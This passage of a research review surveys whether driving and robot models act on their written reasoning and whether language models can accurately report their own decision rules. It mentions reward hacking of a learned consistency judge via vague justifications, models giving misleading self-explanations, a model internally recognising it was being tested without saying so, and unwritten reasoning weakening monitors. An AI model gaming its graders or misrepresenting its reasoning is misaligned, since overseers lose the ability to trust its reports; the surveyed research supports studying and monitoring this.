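Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, investigated why traces help. They trained some robot models on a mixture of examples with and without traces, so that the models could later act without writing anything. The success rates were:

| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 67.4% | 50.5% |
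| Trained with traces, run without them | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained and run with traces | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, almost all the benefit came from training. Learning to write about objects and positions probably gave the network a better internal description of the scene, which it could use without writing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks varied so little that the model could memorise the reasoning. They also replaced the trace with meaningless tokens, which gave the network more computation but lowered success to about 64 per cent.

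On the real robot, leaving out the trace lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. Most of the extra failures came from picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle, which a trace describing where things were might have prevented. But writing a trace slowed the robot to about one decision a second, roughly a third of its usual rate.

The reasoning trace mattered less in a similar experiment on driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues trained driving models with different inputs removed. Removing the reasoning barely changed the quality of the plans, but removing the navigation instructions and the car's own state made them much worse. They propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

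Experiments like these show whether a model needs a trace, but not whether it follows the trace it has written. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Song and colleagues' study, which compares separately trained models. To find out whether a single model acts on its reasons, researchers have to intervene on its trace.

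### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is true

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning *functional* if it improves decisions and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached them. Reasoning can be one without the other. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, training on reasoning traces improved a robot's performance even when it no longer wrote them. A trace could also accurately describe how a model reached a bad decision.

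The researchers first looked for a link between good reasons and good driving in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. Alpamayo's language network writes a one-sentence reason, and a second network uses that sentence and the visual information to generate the trajectory. The models are trained first to imitate annotated drives and then with reinforcement learning.

For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the text from before and after reinforcement learning and judged whether each version fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues also recorded which version predicted the human driver's path more accurately. Steering improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the later text, but it also improved where neither text fitted the road and where the earlier text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, the gains for speed were similar whether or not the text fitted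 the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call this link inconclusive, and it is hard to conclude more from 200 scenes split into six categories. The trajectory network may also have improved independently of the text.

### From the camera image to the trajectory

Their own driving model writes its reasons in a fixed order, which makes each step easier to check. From an observation *o*, which includes the camera image, it produces:

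- z₁, a description of the scene
- z₂, a justification for what the car should do
- z₃, a manoeuvre, made up of one label for speed and one for steering, such as "yield" and "lane keeping"
- a, a trajectory of 24 points covering the next six seconds

In an ideally faithful model, each step would depend only on the step before it:

P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

Each factor is the probability of one step given the previous one. In a real model, every step can also depend on the image and all the earlier text, so the stated manoeuvre may have no effect on the trajectory.

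Foutter and colleagues therefore define *mechanistic faithfulness* by an intervention. Suppose an experimenter overwrites step k with different text, z′. Whatever follows must then come from the new text alone:

P(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of P(a | z₃) over the later steps that follow from z′

The word "do" marks a value set by hand. If the experimenter changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the image must have no separate influence that could return the car to its lane.

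No usable driving model could meet this definition literally. The label "turn right" doesn't include the position of the junction, so a model that planned its path from the label alone would soon hit a kerb. A more practical requirement is that changing the reason should change the path accordingly, while the model still uses the image to work out the exact path.

### Five consistency checks

Testing interventions throughout training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use a substitute, *behavioural faithfulness*, which a judge can assess by reading finished traces. It consists of five checks:

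1. Does the scene description match the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory also do what the justification describes?

A trace passes only if it passes all five checks. The fifth is needed because the justification and the path can contradict each other even when both fit the label. For example, "yield" fits both a justification that calls for a full stop and a path that only slows down. In practice, Gemini judged the second check against the image and had instructions to ignore the scene description, so the link between the description and the justification was not tested.

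Foutter and colleagues argue that passing the checks is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. If each step comes from the one before, the two should agree, so a contradiction shows that one did not lead to the other. Passing is not sufficient, because a model can write a consistent explanation and calculate its path without using it. The tape-following corridor robot, for example, could pass every check by writing that it was heading for the light.

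Even the claim of necessity requires the extra assumption that every step follows sensibly from the one before. A model might describe an obstacle that isn't there and then brake because of that description. Its explanation would correctly give the reason for braking but fail the first check.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. On an empty simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it did not finish the route in any of four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The imaginary obstacles were apparently part of the reason the car got stuck. The first check therefore measures whether an explanation describes the road correctly, which matters for safety but is different from fidelity.

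### Training with Pinocchio

To reward consistency during training, Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a network that estimates how likely a trace is to pass each check. They trained it on 40,000 traces that Gemini had labeled. Some came from Gemini or from the driving model, and others contained contradictions the researchers had added on purpose.

Pinocchio's *balanced accuracy* was 0.87 on 250 traces kept out of training. This measure averages its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples, so always answering "consistent" would score 0.5. Pinocchio scored highest on whether the manoeuvre followed from the justification (0.94) and lowest on the first two checks (0.81 and 0.78), which depend on reading the image.

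The driving model then trained by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, with this reward:

reward = −(trajectory error) + log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅ + format reward

The trajectory error is the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and each p is Pinocchio's probability for one check. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to about −0.5. If a clear contradiction lowers one of them to 0.01, the sum falls to about −5.

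For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model with different rewards. They tested all of them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Trajectory error | Traces passing all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for trajectory | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward from a model judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for trajectory and from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

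The model judge scored each answer by its agreement with the reference trace and path. Training with this judge produced better scene descriptions than Pinocchio did, with 76.9 per cent matching the image compared with 69.2 per cent. Pinocchio's trajectories matched their justifications more often, at 71.1 per cent compared with 64.8 per cent, but its trajectory error was about 4 per cent higher than with the trajectory reward alone.

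The trajectory reward raised consistency by almost 16 points, although it did not reward better text. Most of the gain came from the checks on the trajectory. A car that drives more sensibly will more often do what a sensible sentence describes, even if the sentence has no influence on its driving.

Another version came closer to the mechanistic definition, with a reward that was higher when the model was more confident in its trajectory after its own reasons than after reasons for a different manoeuvre. This version passed all five checks 43.9 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the version trained with the trajectory reward. The checks do not measure which of these models depends most on its trace, since that would require overwriting the traces of the finished models.

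### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini generated the original traces, labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test. Four people reviewed its judgements on 100 traces, and it agreed with their majority 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check. This supports using Gemini to label ordinary traces.

It is weaker evidence about a model trained to score well with Pinocchio. Reinforcement learning favors any text that Pinocchio scores highly, even by mistake. Because Pinocchio learned from Gemini, Gemini may make the same mistakes when it grades the test. People could check this by scoring the trained models' traces themselves.

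Gemini's scoring instructions also count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it is too vague to make a specific claim about movement. A model could therefore raise its score by replacing "I will brake to a stop" with "I will proceed with care". Comparing the number of specific claims before and after training would show whether this happened.

### Hazards added to the road

Consistency matters most in situations that call for an unusual response. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini paint a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. They then compared each model's output before and after the change, with Gemini again as the judge:

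| Model | Text responded | Trajectory responded | Both responded consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with trajectory reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with model judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. But 7.6 per cent of 66 scenes is five, and 4.6 per cent is about three, so the improvement is a difference of about two scenes. The difference in trajectories, about 21 scenes against 10, is less likely to be due to chance.

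The Pinocchio-trained model's trajectory responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its text addressed it properly in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted appropriately without fully explaining the hazard. Some of those traces may have mentioned it vaguely. Even so, visual information seems to have reached the trajectory by a route other than the stated reasons.

In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained on trajectory error wrote that it needed to slow down, but its planned speed went up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing. The Pinocchio-trained model changed its justification and braked. An owner reading only the text would have expected all three cars to give way.

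All these tests were *open-loop*, meaning the model predicted a path but never drove it. In real driving, a small error changes what the car sees next, which can lead to further errors. Foutter and colleagues name closed-loop testing, where the car does move, as an important next step.

### Changing a driving model's reasons

According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), driving benchmarks usually score behaviour without testing whether the written reasoning caused it. Manalu and colleagues tested for this causal link in four finished models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model generate a new trajectory from the edited text and the same images.

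Some edits deleted the trace or replaced it with meaningless filler. Others changed its meaning, for instance by reversing "left" and "right" or inserting a decision from another scene. Any change in wording might disturb a network slightly, so the researchers also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. The table shows how far each kind of edit moved the trajectory on average. The last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras, for comparison.

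| Model | Text deleted or replaced by filler | Meaning changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.39 to 0.45 m | 0.01 to 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.18 to 0.19 m | −0.02 to 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.03 to 0.22 m | 0.07 to 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 to 0.10 m | 0.48 to 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of some text in the reasoning trace than on its meaning. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace made almost no difference, but changing the trace's meaning moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. Only deleting traces would have wrongly suggested that they have no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's driving.

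Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the trajectories that followed. When AutoVLA's trace gave the direction as left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, which is about chance. AutoVLA's traces therefore matched its movements far more often, even though they had less influence on those movements than Alpamayo 1.5's traces had, and little influence overall.

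Part of this contrast may come from how it was measured. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, which can determine both its text and its path. Alpamayo often writes about small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left still ends up to the right of where it started.

In another test, the researchers digitally removed objects that the models had named as reasons. The new traces no longer mentioned those objects, so the text did depend on the scene, but the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left for a different vehicle, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

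### Agreement without influence

Nguyen and colleagues also found, in the driving simulator CARLA, that a model's actions can agree with its written reasons without depending on what those reasons mean. ORION's actions agreed with its text better than Alpamayo 1.5's did in most situations. The researchers then took one trace that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. ORION reacted to the inserted text regardless of its meaning. The original trace shortened the planned path at 81.9 per cent of steps, the same words shuffled into nonsense did so at 81.4 per cent, and the single word "depicts", repeated, did so at 90.4 per cent.

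Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened its planned path on an empty road, and text about accelerating lengthened it. In closed-loop driving with text about a car that wasn't there, Alpamayo was about 20 metres behind where it would normally have been after 5.9 seconds. As a control, the researchers used the same method to put each model's own reasoning trace back in, and its planned path did not change.

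An influential trace can also do harm. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four simulated trials when the text falsely stated that the road was clear. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, and the model always stopped without the false text. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the effects may be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real images and may have trouble reading simulated ones.

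Correcting false text might prevent a crash. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote about the green light for traffic going straight on. When they replaced this with text about the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

A separate network, TRUST, was then trained to spot reasoning traces that are likely to turn out wrong and steer the model towards better wording as it writes. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, as judged by another AI model. In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 46 (15.3 per cent) to 32 (10.7 per cent).

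Collisions across all 888 drives fell by less, from about 144 to 136, so they must have risen slightly in the easier drives. The researchers also chose the difficult drives because the original model went far off course in them, and a model's worst runs tend to look better on a second attempt. But picking the best of four traces did not reduce collisions in the same drives, so this selection probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

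### The same question for a robot arm

Karnik and colleagues got a different result with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a new trace before every ten movements. With TRUST, the model's statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent accurate, but its success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent.

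The arm often did not do what the model's text described. When the unsteered model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise barely moved. Some of those statements may have described a grasp still several steps away, but that would not explain the movements in the wrong direction.

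Replacing the traces had no clear effect on success either. Over 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86 per cent of the time with its own traces, 89 per cent with correct ones, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with none. With so few attempts, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

But the same model's traces can strongly affect what it does, as Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so the robot had to rely on language to know what to do. With the correct instruction, it succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. When they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a stove to a box of cream cheese, the model wrote a matching wrong trace and success fell to 11.5 per cent. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the trace the model would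 have written for the correct instruction. Success rose to 59.3 per cent and improved on all ten tasks.

A wrong trace with the right instruction lowered success to 76.5 per cent, so the robot used both texts. Before running the main test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. Some of that gap may come from the conflict between the two texts, or from how the trace was inserted.

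The two studies are compatible if a trace matters most when it contains information that the robot can't easily get elsewhere. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the arm could often get the information it needed from the instruction and the image. Trinh and colleagues made the trace the only input that named the right object. They had earlier found that wrong traces lowered scores by about 19 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3 to 6 points on sets of tasks where the scene revealed more of the answer. Similarly, false text made Alpamayo 1.5 disregard a pedestrian at the kerb but not a car that filled the lane.

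## Language models trained to report their own decision rules

Nobody can look up the true reason for a driving model's movement, so researchers who doubt its reasoning trace have to edit the trace and see whether the planned path changes. Language models allow a more direct check. Researchers can train one to follow a decision rule they chose, without ever stating the rule, then ask the model for its rule and compare the answer with the one they trained in.

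These experiments use language models instead of robots to study the same question of whether a network that learned to act from examples can also describe what it learned. Many robot and driving models now contain a language model, so the results may also apply to them.

### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted rules in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between two condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight, w, between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher total:

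total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value for one attribute, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 40 and ceiling height a weight of −60, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The condo with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height gets 36 − 48 = −12. The one with 0.5 and 0.2 gets 20 − 12 = 8, so Macbeth chooses the darker condo with the lower ceiling.

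Plunkett and colleagues *fine-tuned* the models (gave already trained models further training) on 50 choices per character. Each example included the options and the choice, but not the weights. The weights were random, so the models could not use common sense to guess them.

A model may learn a planted rule imperfectly, so the researchers also measured the rule it actually used. They had it make 50 new choices per character and calculated the weights that best fit them. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

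In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model had no earlier choices in front of it from which to work out the answer. The table shows the correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it used:

| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rules, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted rules, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
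| Untrained decisions, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained decisions, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for about 29 per cent (0.54 squared) of the variation in the weights GPT-4o used. After training on reports, this rises to about 55 per cent. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight would still have a correlation of 1. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

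The researchers trained the models to report better by giving them the correct weights for 50 of the characters, then tested them on the other 50 so that they couldn't succeed by repeating weights they had been given. They then swapped the groups and did the same again.

The untrained decisions involved 100 new characters and new kinds of choice, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, so the models had to rely on their existing associations. This test matters most for explaining ordinary models, because nobody has planted their rules. But the preference weights here are not random, so a model's choices and its description of its preferences could match because both are sensible, even if the description had no connection to the choices. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how much of the match comes from common sense.

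### Three ways to give a correct report

A model that correctly reports Macbeth's weights may have real access to its rule. In that case, its report depends on the same internal quantities that determine its choices, and would change if those quantities changed.

The model may instead be inferring from remembered behaviour that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Training on the 50 choices changed the network, and it may have retained enough from them to support this inference. Anyone with the same 50 records could reach this conclusion without access to the network.

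A model's report can also be a guess that is true of most agents. Most buyers prefer a large condo to a small one, so a model that reports this preference will often be right about itself as well as other buyers.

Plunkett and colleagues confirmed with a control that random weights make such guesses useless. The original models, which had never seen the choices, reported weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those the fine-tuned models used. But the fine-tuned models could still have inferred their weights from choices they remembered. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that learning the weights may also have taught the models to report them.

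### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests for privileged access by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model, given the same records, predicts that behaviour.

In a typical question, the model is given the start of a sentence and has to predict the second character of its continuation. It must answer without first writing the continuation or any reasoning. The researchers find the true answer by having the model continue the sentence in a separate conversation. In other questions, the model has to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour wealth.

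Binder and colleagues trained the models on 30,000 examples from six sets of tasks and tested them on six other sets. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They then trained each outsider on the same number and mix of examples of the other model's behaviour:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
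| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in capability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This further training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had only been relying on facts it had learned about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched that behaviour more often.

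Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute its continuation, "Fuji", in its earlier layers, then pick out the second letter, "u", in its later layers. The researchers did not look inside the models to confirm this.

Self-simulation would give a model real access to what it will do, but not directly to why it will do it. If the corridor robot could run its own policy internally, it could correctly report that it was about to roll forward without being able to report whether it was following the tape or the light. To find the reason, it would have to simulate itself again with the light removed, much as Debrief reran the pilot's decisions with facts deleted.

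The advantage disappeared on some harder questions. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. Self-simulation could explain these failures, since a network probably can't compute a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer.

The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Both models had learned something true about Llama, but an outsider could learn it from records. This is discouraging for self-explanation, because a question about what would sway a decision is closer to what a robot's owner wants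 to know than a question about the second letter of a word.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

An outsider may also do worse simply because it is a very different network. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that every model is more similar to itself than to any other, so they included pairs of models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

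One of their tests used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so its preference between two sentences can be calculated without asking it anything:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

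A study of 21 open models found no such advantage. The match between two models depended on how similar they were, and comparing a model with itself gave no additional benefit. All of the models picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance, so they were not simply confused by the questions.

This does not contradict Binder and colleagues' result, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves. But it does show that the earlier experiment lacked a control using a model very similar to Llama. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a more similar model might have predicted Llama's behavior almost as well as Llama did.

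A related dispute concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its own temperature. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal example of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

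*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a man who learns he has a fever by reading a thermometer somebody else used on him while he slept. The paper proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In one study, four models wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences at different temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither did better than chance. The models were applying a general rule that odd text comes from high temperatures. That rule holds for most language models, but it failed when the text was odd because the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence.

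### Detecting a change inside the network

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly and ask whether it detects the change. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added patterns representing concepts to Claude's activations. Some Claude models sometimes reported an injected thought, and they rarely did so when nothing had been injected.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this task requires access to internal states, but suspect that the models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged and used an instruction in the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

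The Claude models that Lindsey used could not be tested. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Claude's pattern when they could answer only whether or not there had been an injection. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. They still couldn't tell injections from prompt changes when given a third option for prompt changes.

Singh and colleagues also require an introspecting network to represent its own states as states, in addition to using them. Self-simulation would not meet this condition. The condition seems stricter than necessary for explaining a robot. An owner can use an accurate report of the robot's decision rule regardless of how the network produced it, as long as the report stays correct when the rule changes.

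Some recent results are positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests and finds that leading models show privileged access to their own policies on them, but success on one task or with one model does not readily carry over to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Training a model to describe its computations

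Predicting an output doesn't explain it, so other researchers train models to report what influenced it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use interventions to find the correct answers for this training. They keep the model being explained, called the *target*, fixed and train a separate copy of it as the *explainer*. They also train different models as explainers for the same target.

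In one task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers remove the hint, run the target again and record whether its answer changes and, if so, to what. The explainer learns to predict both. Its prediction is a simple explanation of a decision rule because it identifies whether the hint determined the answer.

In another task, they replace some of the target's internal activations with activations from a different sentence. For example, while the target completes "Paris is the capital of", they might insert activations from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes from France, and what the new answer is. The table shows how often each explainer got both parts right for the target Qwen3-8B:

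| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half. Accurate prediction required training, and the same training worked better on a copy of the target than on another model.

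The advantage in the hint task may come from self-simulation. A copy of Qwen has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes, so it can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Even if the copy succeeds this way, its report is still about a cause, because it correctly predicts the result of an intervention.

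Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe what an activation pattern represents. If a pattern is strongest on the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". An AI judge scored the descriptions against reference descriptions, with 100 as a perfect match. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer trained from a copy of that model scored 76.2, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

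But two models closely related to the target did as well as its copy. The previous version, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and a version of the target trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The advantage therefore seems to depend on similar activations, which agrees with what Song, Mahowald and Hu found for grammar. The 70B model's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first taught it to convert the target's activations into its own format.

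A copy of the target also learns from less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training patterns, the copy reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final score on four measures, while Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 per cent of its own. This matters because producing correct explanations for training takes a lot of resources.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a trained copy is not explaining itself in the strict sense, because training changes the copy and not the target. This could be an advantage for a robot, since engineers could add an explainer without changing how the robot moves. But they would have to check or retrain the explainer whenever they updated the robot's policy.

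### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

Most people use models with no special training in explaining themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary explanations of 18 such models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a true explanation of one answer should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

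For example, a model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another language model, the observer, then reads about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

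Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

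Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five observer models. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The average gain was highest for questions about diabetes, at 42.8 per cent, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent.

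Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent. The model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also measured how often an explanation was highly misleading, meaning that it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in roughly 6 to 9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and the Claude and Gemini models they list.

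In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, but the second contradicts the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

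In the income task, models gave misleading explanations more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble putting their use of relevant features into words. The results do not generally support the idea that models mainly conceal the influence of sensitive characteristics.

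An explanation might help an observer even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for other models' explanations. It was smallest for Gemma 3, where the gains were 35.0 and 33.2 per cent.

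This is evidence of a small amount of privileged access, but other models' explanations produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain that the models' own explanations did. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could supply, such as that older patients are more likely to have heart disease. Such reasons help predict a model that reasons conventionally, but they will fail when a model follows an unusual rule, such as Macbeth's preference for low ceilings.

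The Gemma result is also useful because those models do not write a reasoning trace before answering, whereas the other families' advantage could come partly from rereading a trace that the outside explainer did not have.

### Translating activations from outside

Engineers can also read a model's internal activity without relying on the model's own account of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

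The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, and the second copy could in principle learn to decode a misleading one. However, the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

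Such tools have become more important as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

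### What would have to hold for a robot's movements

A robot's *motor policy* turns camera images and other sensor data into movements. The results from language models would carry over to robots only if the part of the robot that writes the report had information from the part that chooses the movement. In GPT-4o, the same network chooses the condo and reports the weights. In Alpamayo, the language network could at best report what it passes on to the trajectory network, unless engineers also gave it that network's activations.

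The rule would also have to be expressible in words. Macbeth's rule has five named attributes, each with one weight. A motor policy may depend on the exact curve of a cup's handle or on small changes in force, which have no ready names. Someone would have to choose a vocabulary that captures what matters, as with policy graphs and ESP agents. A report limited to "near" and "fragile" could be accurate about the choice of object but omit why the gripper closed too early.

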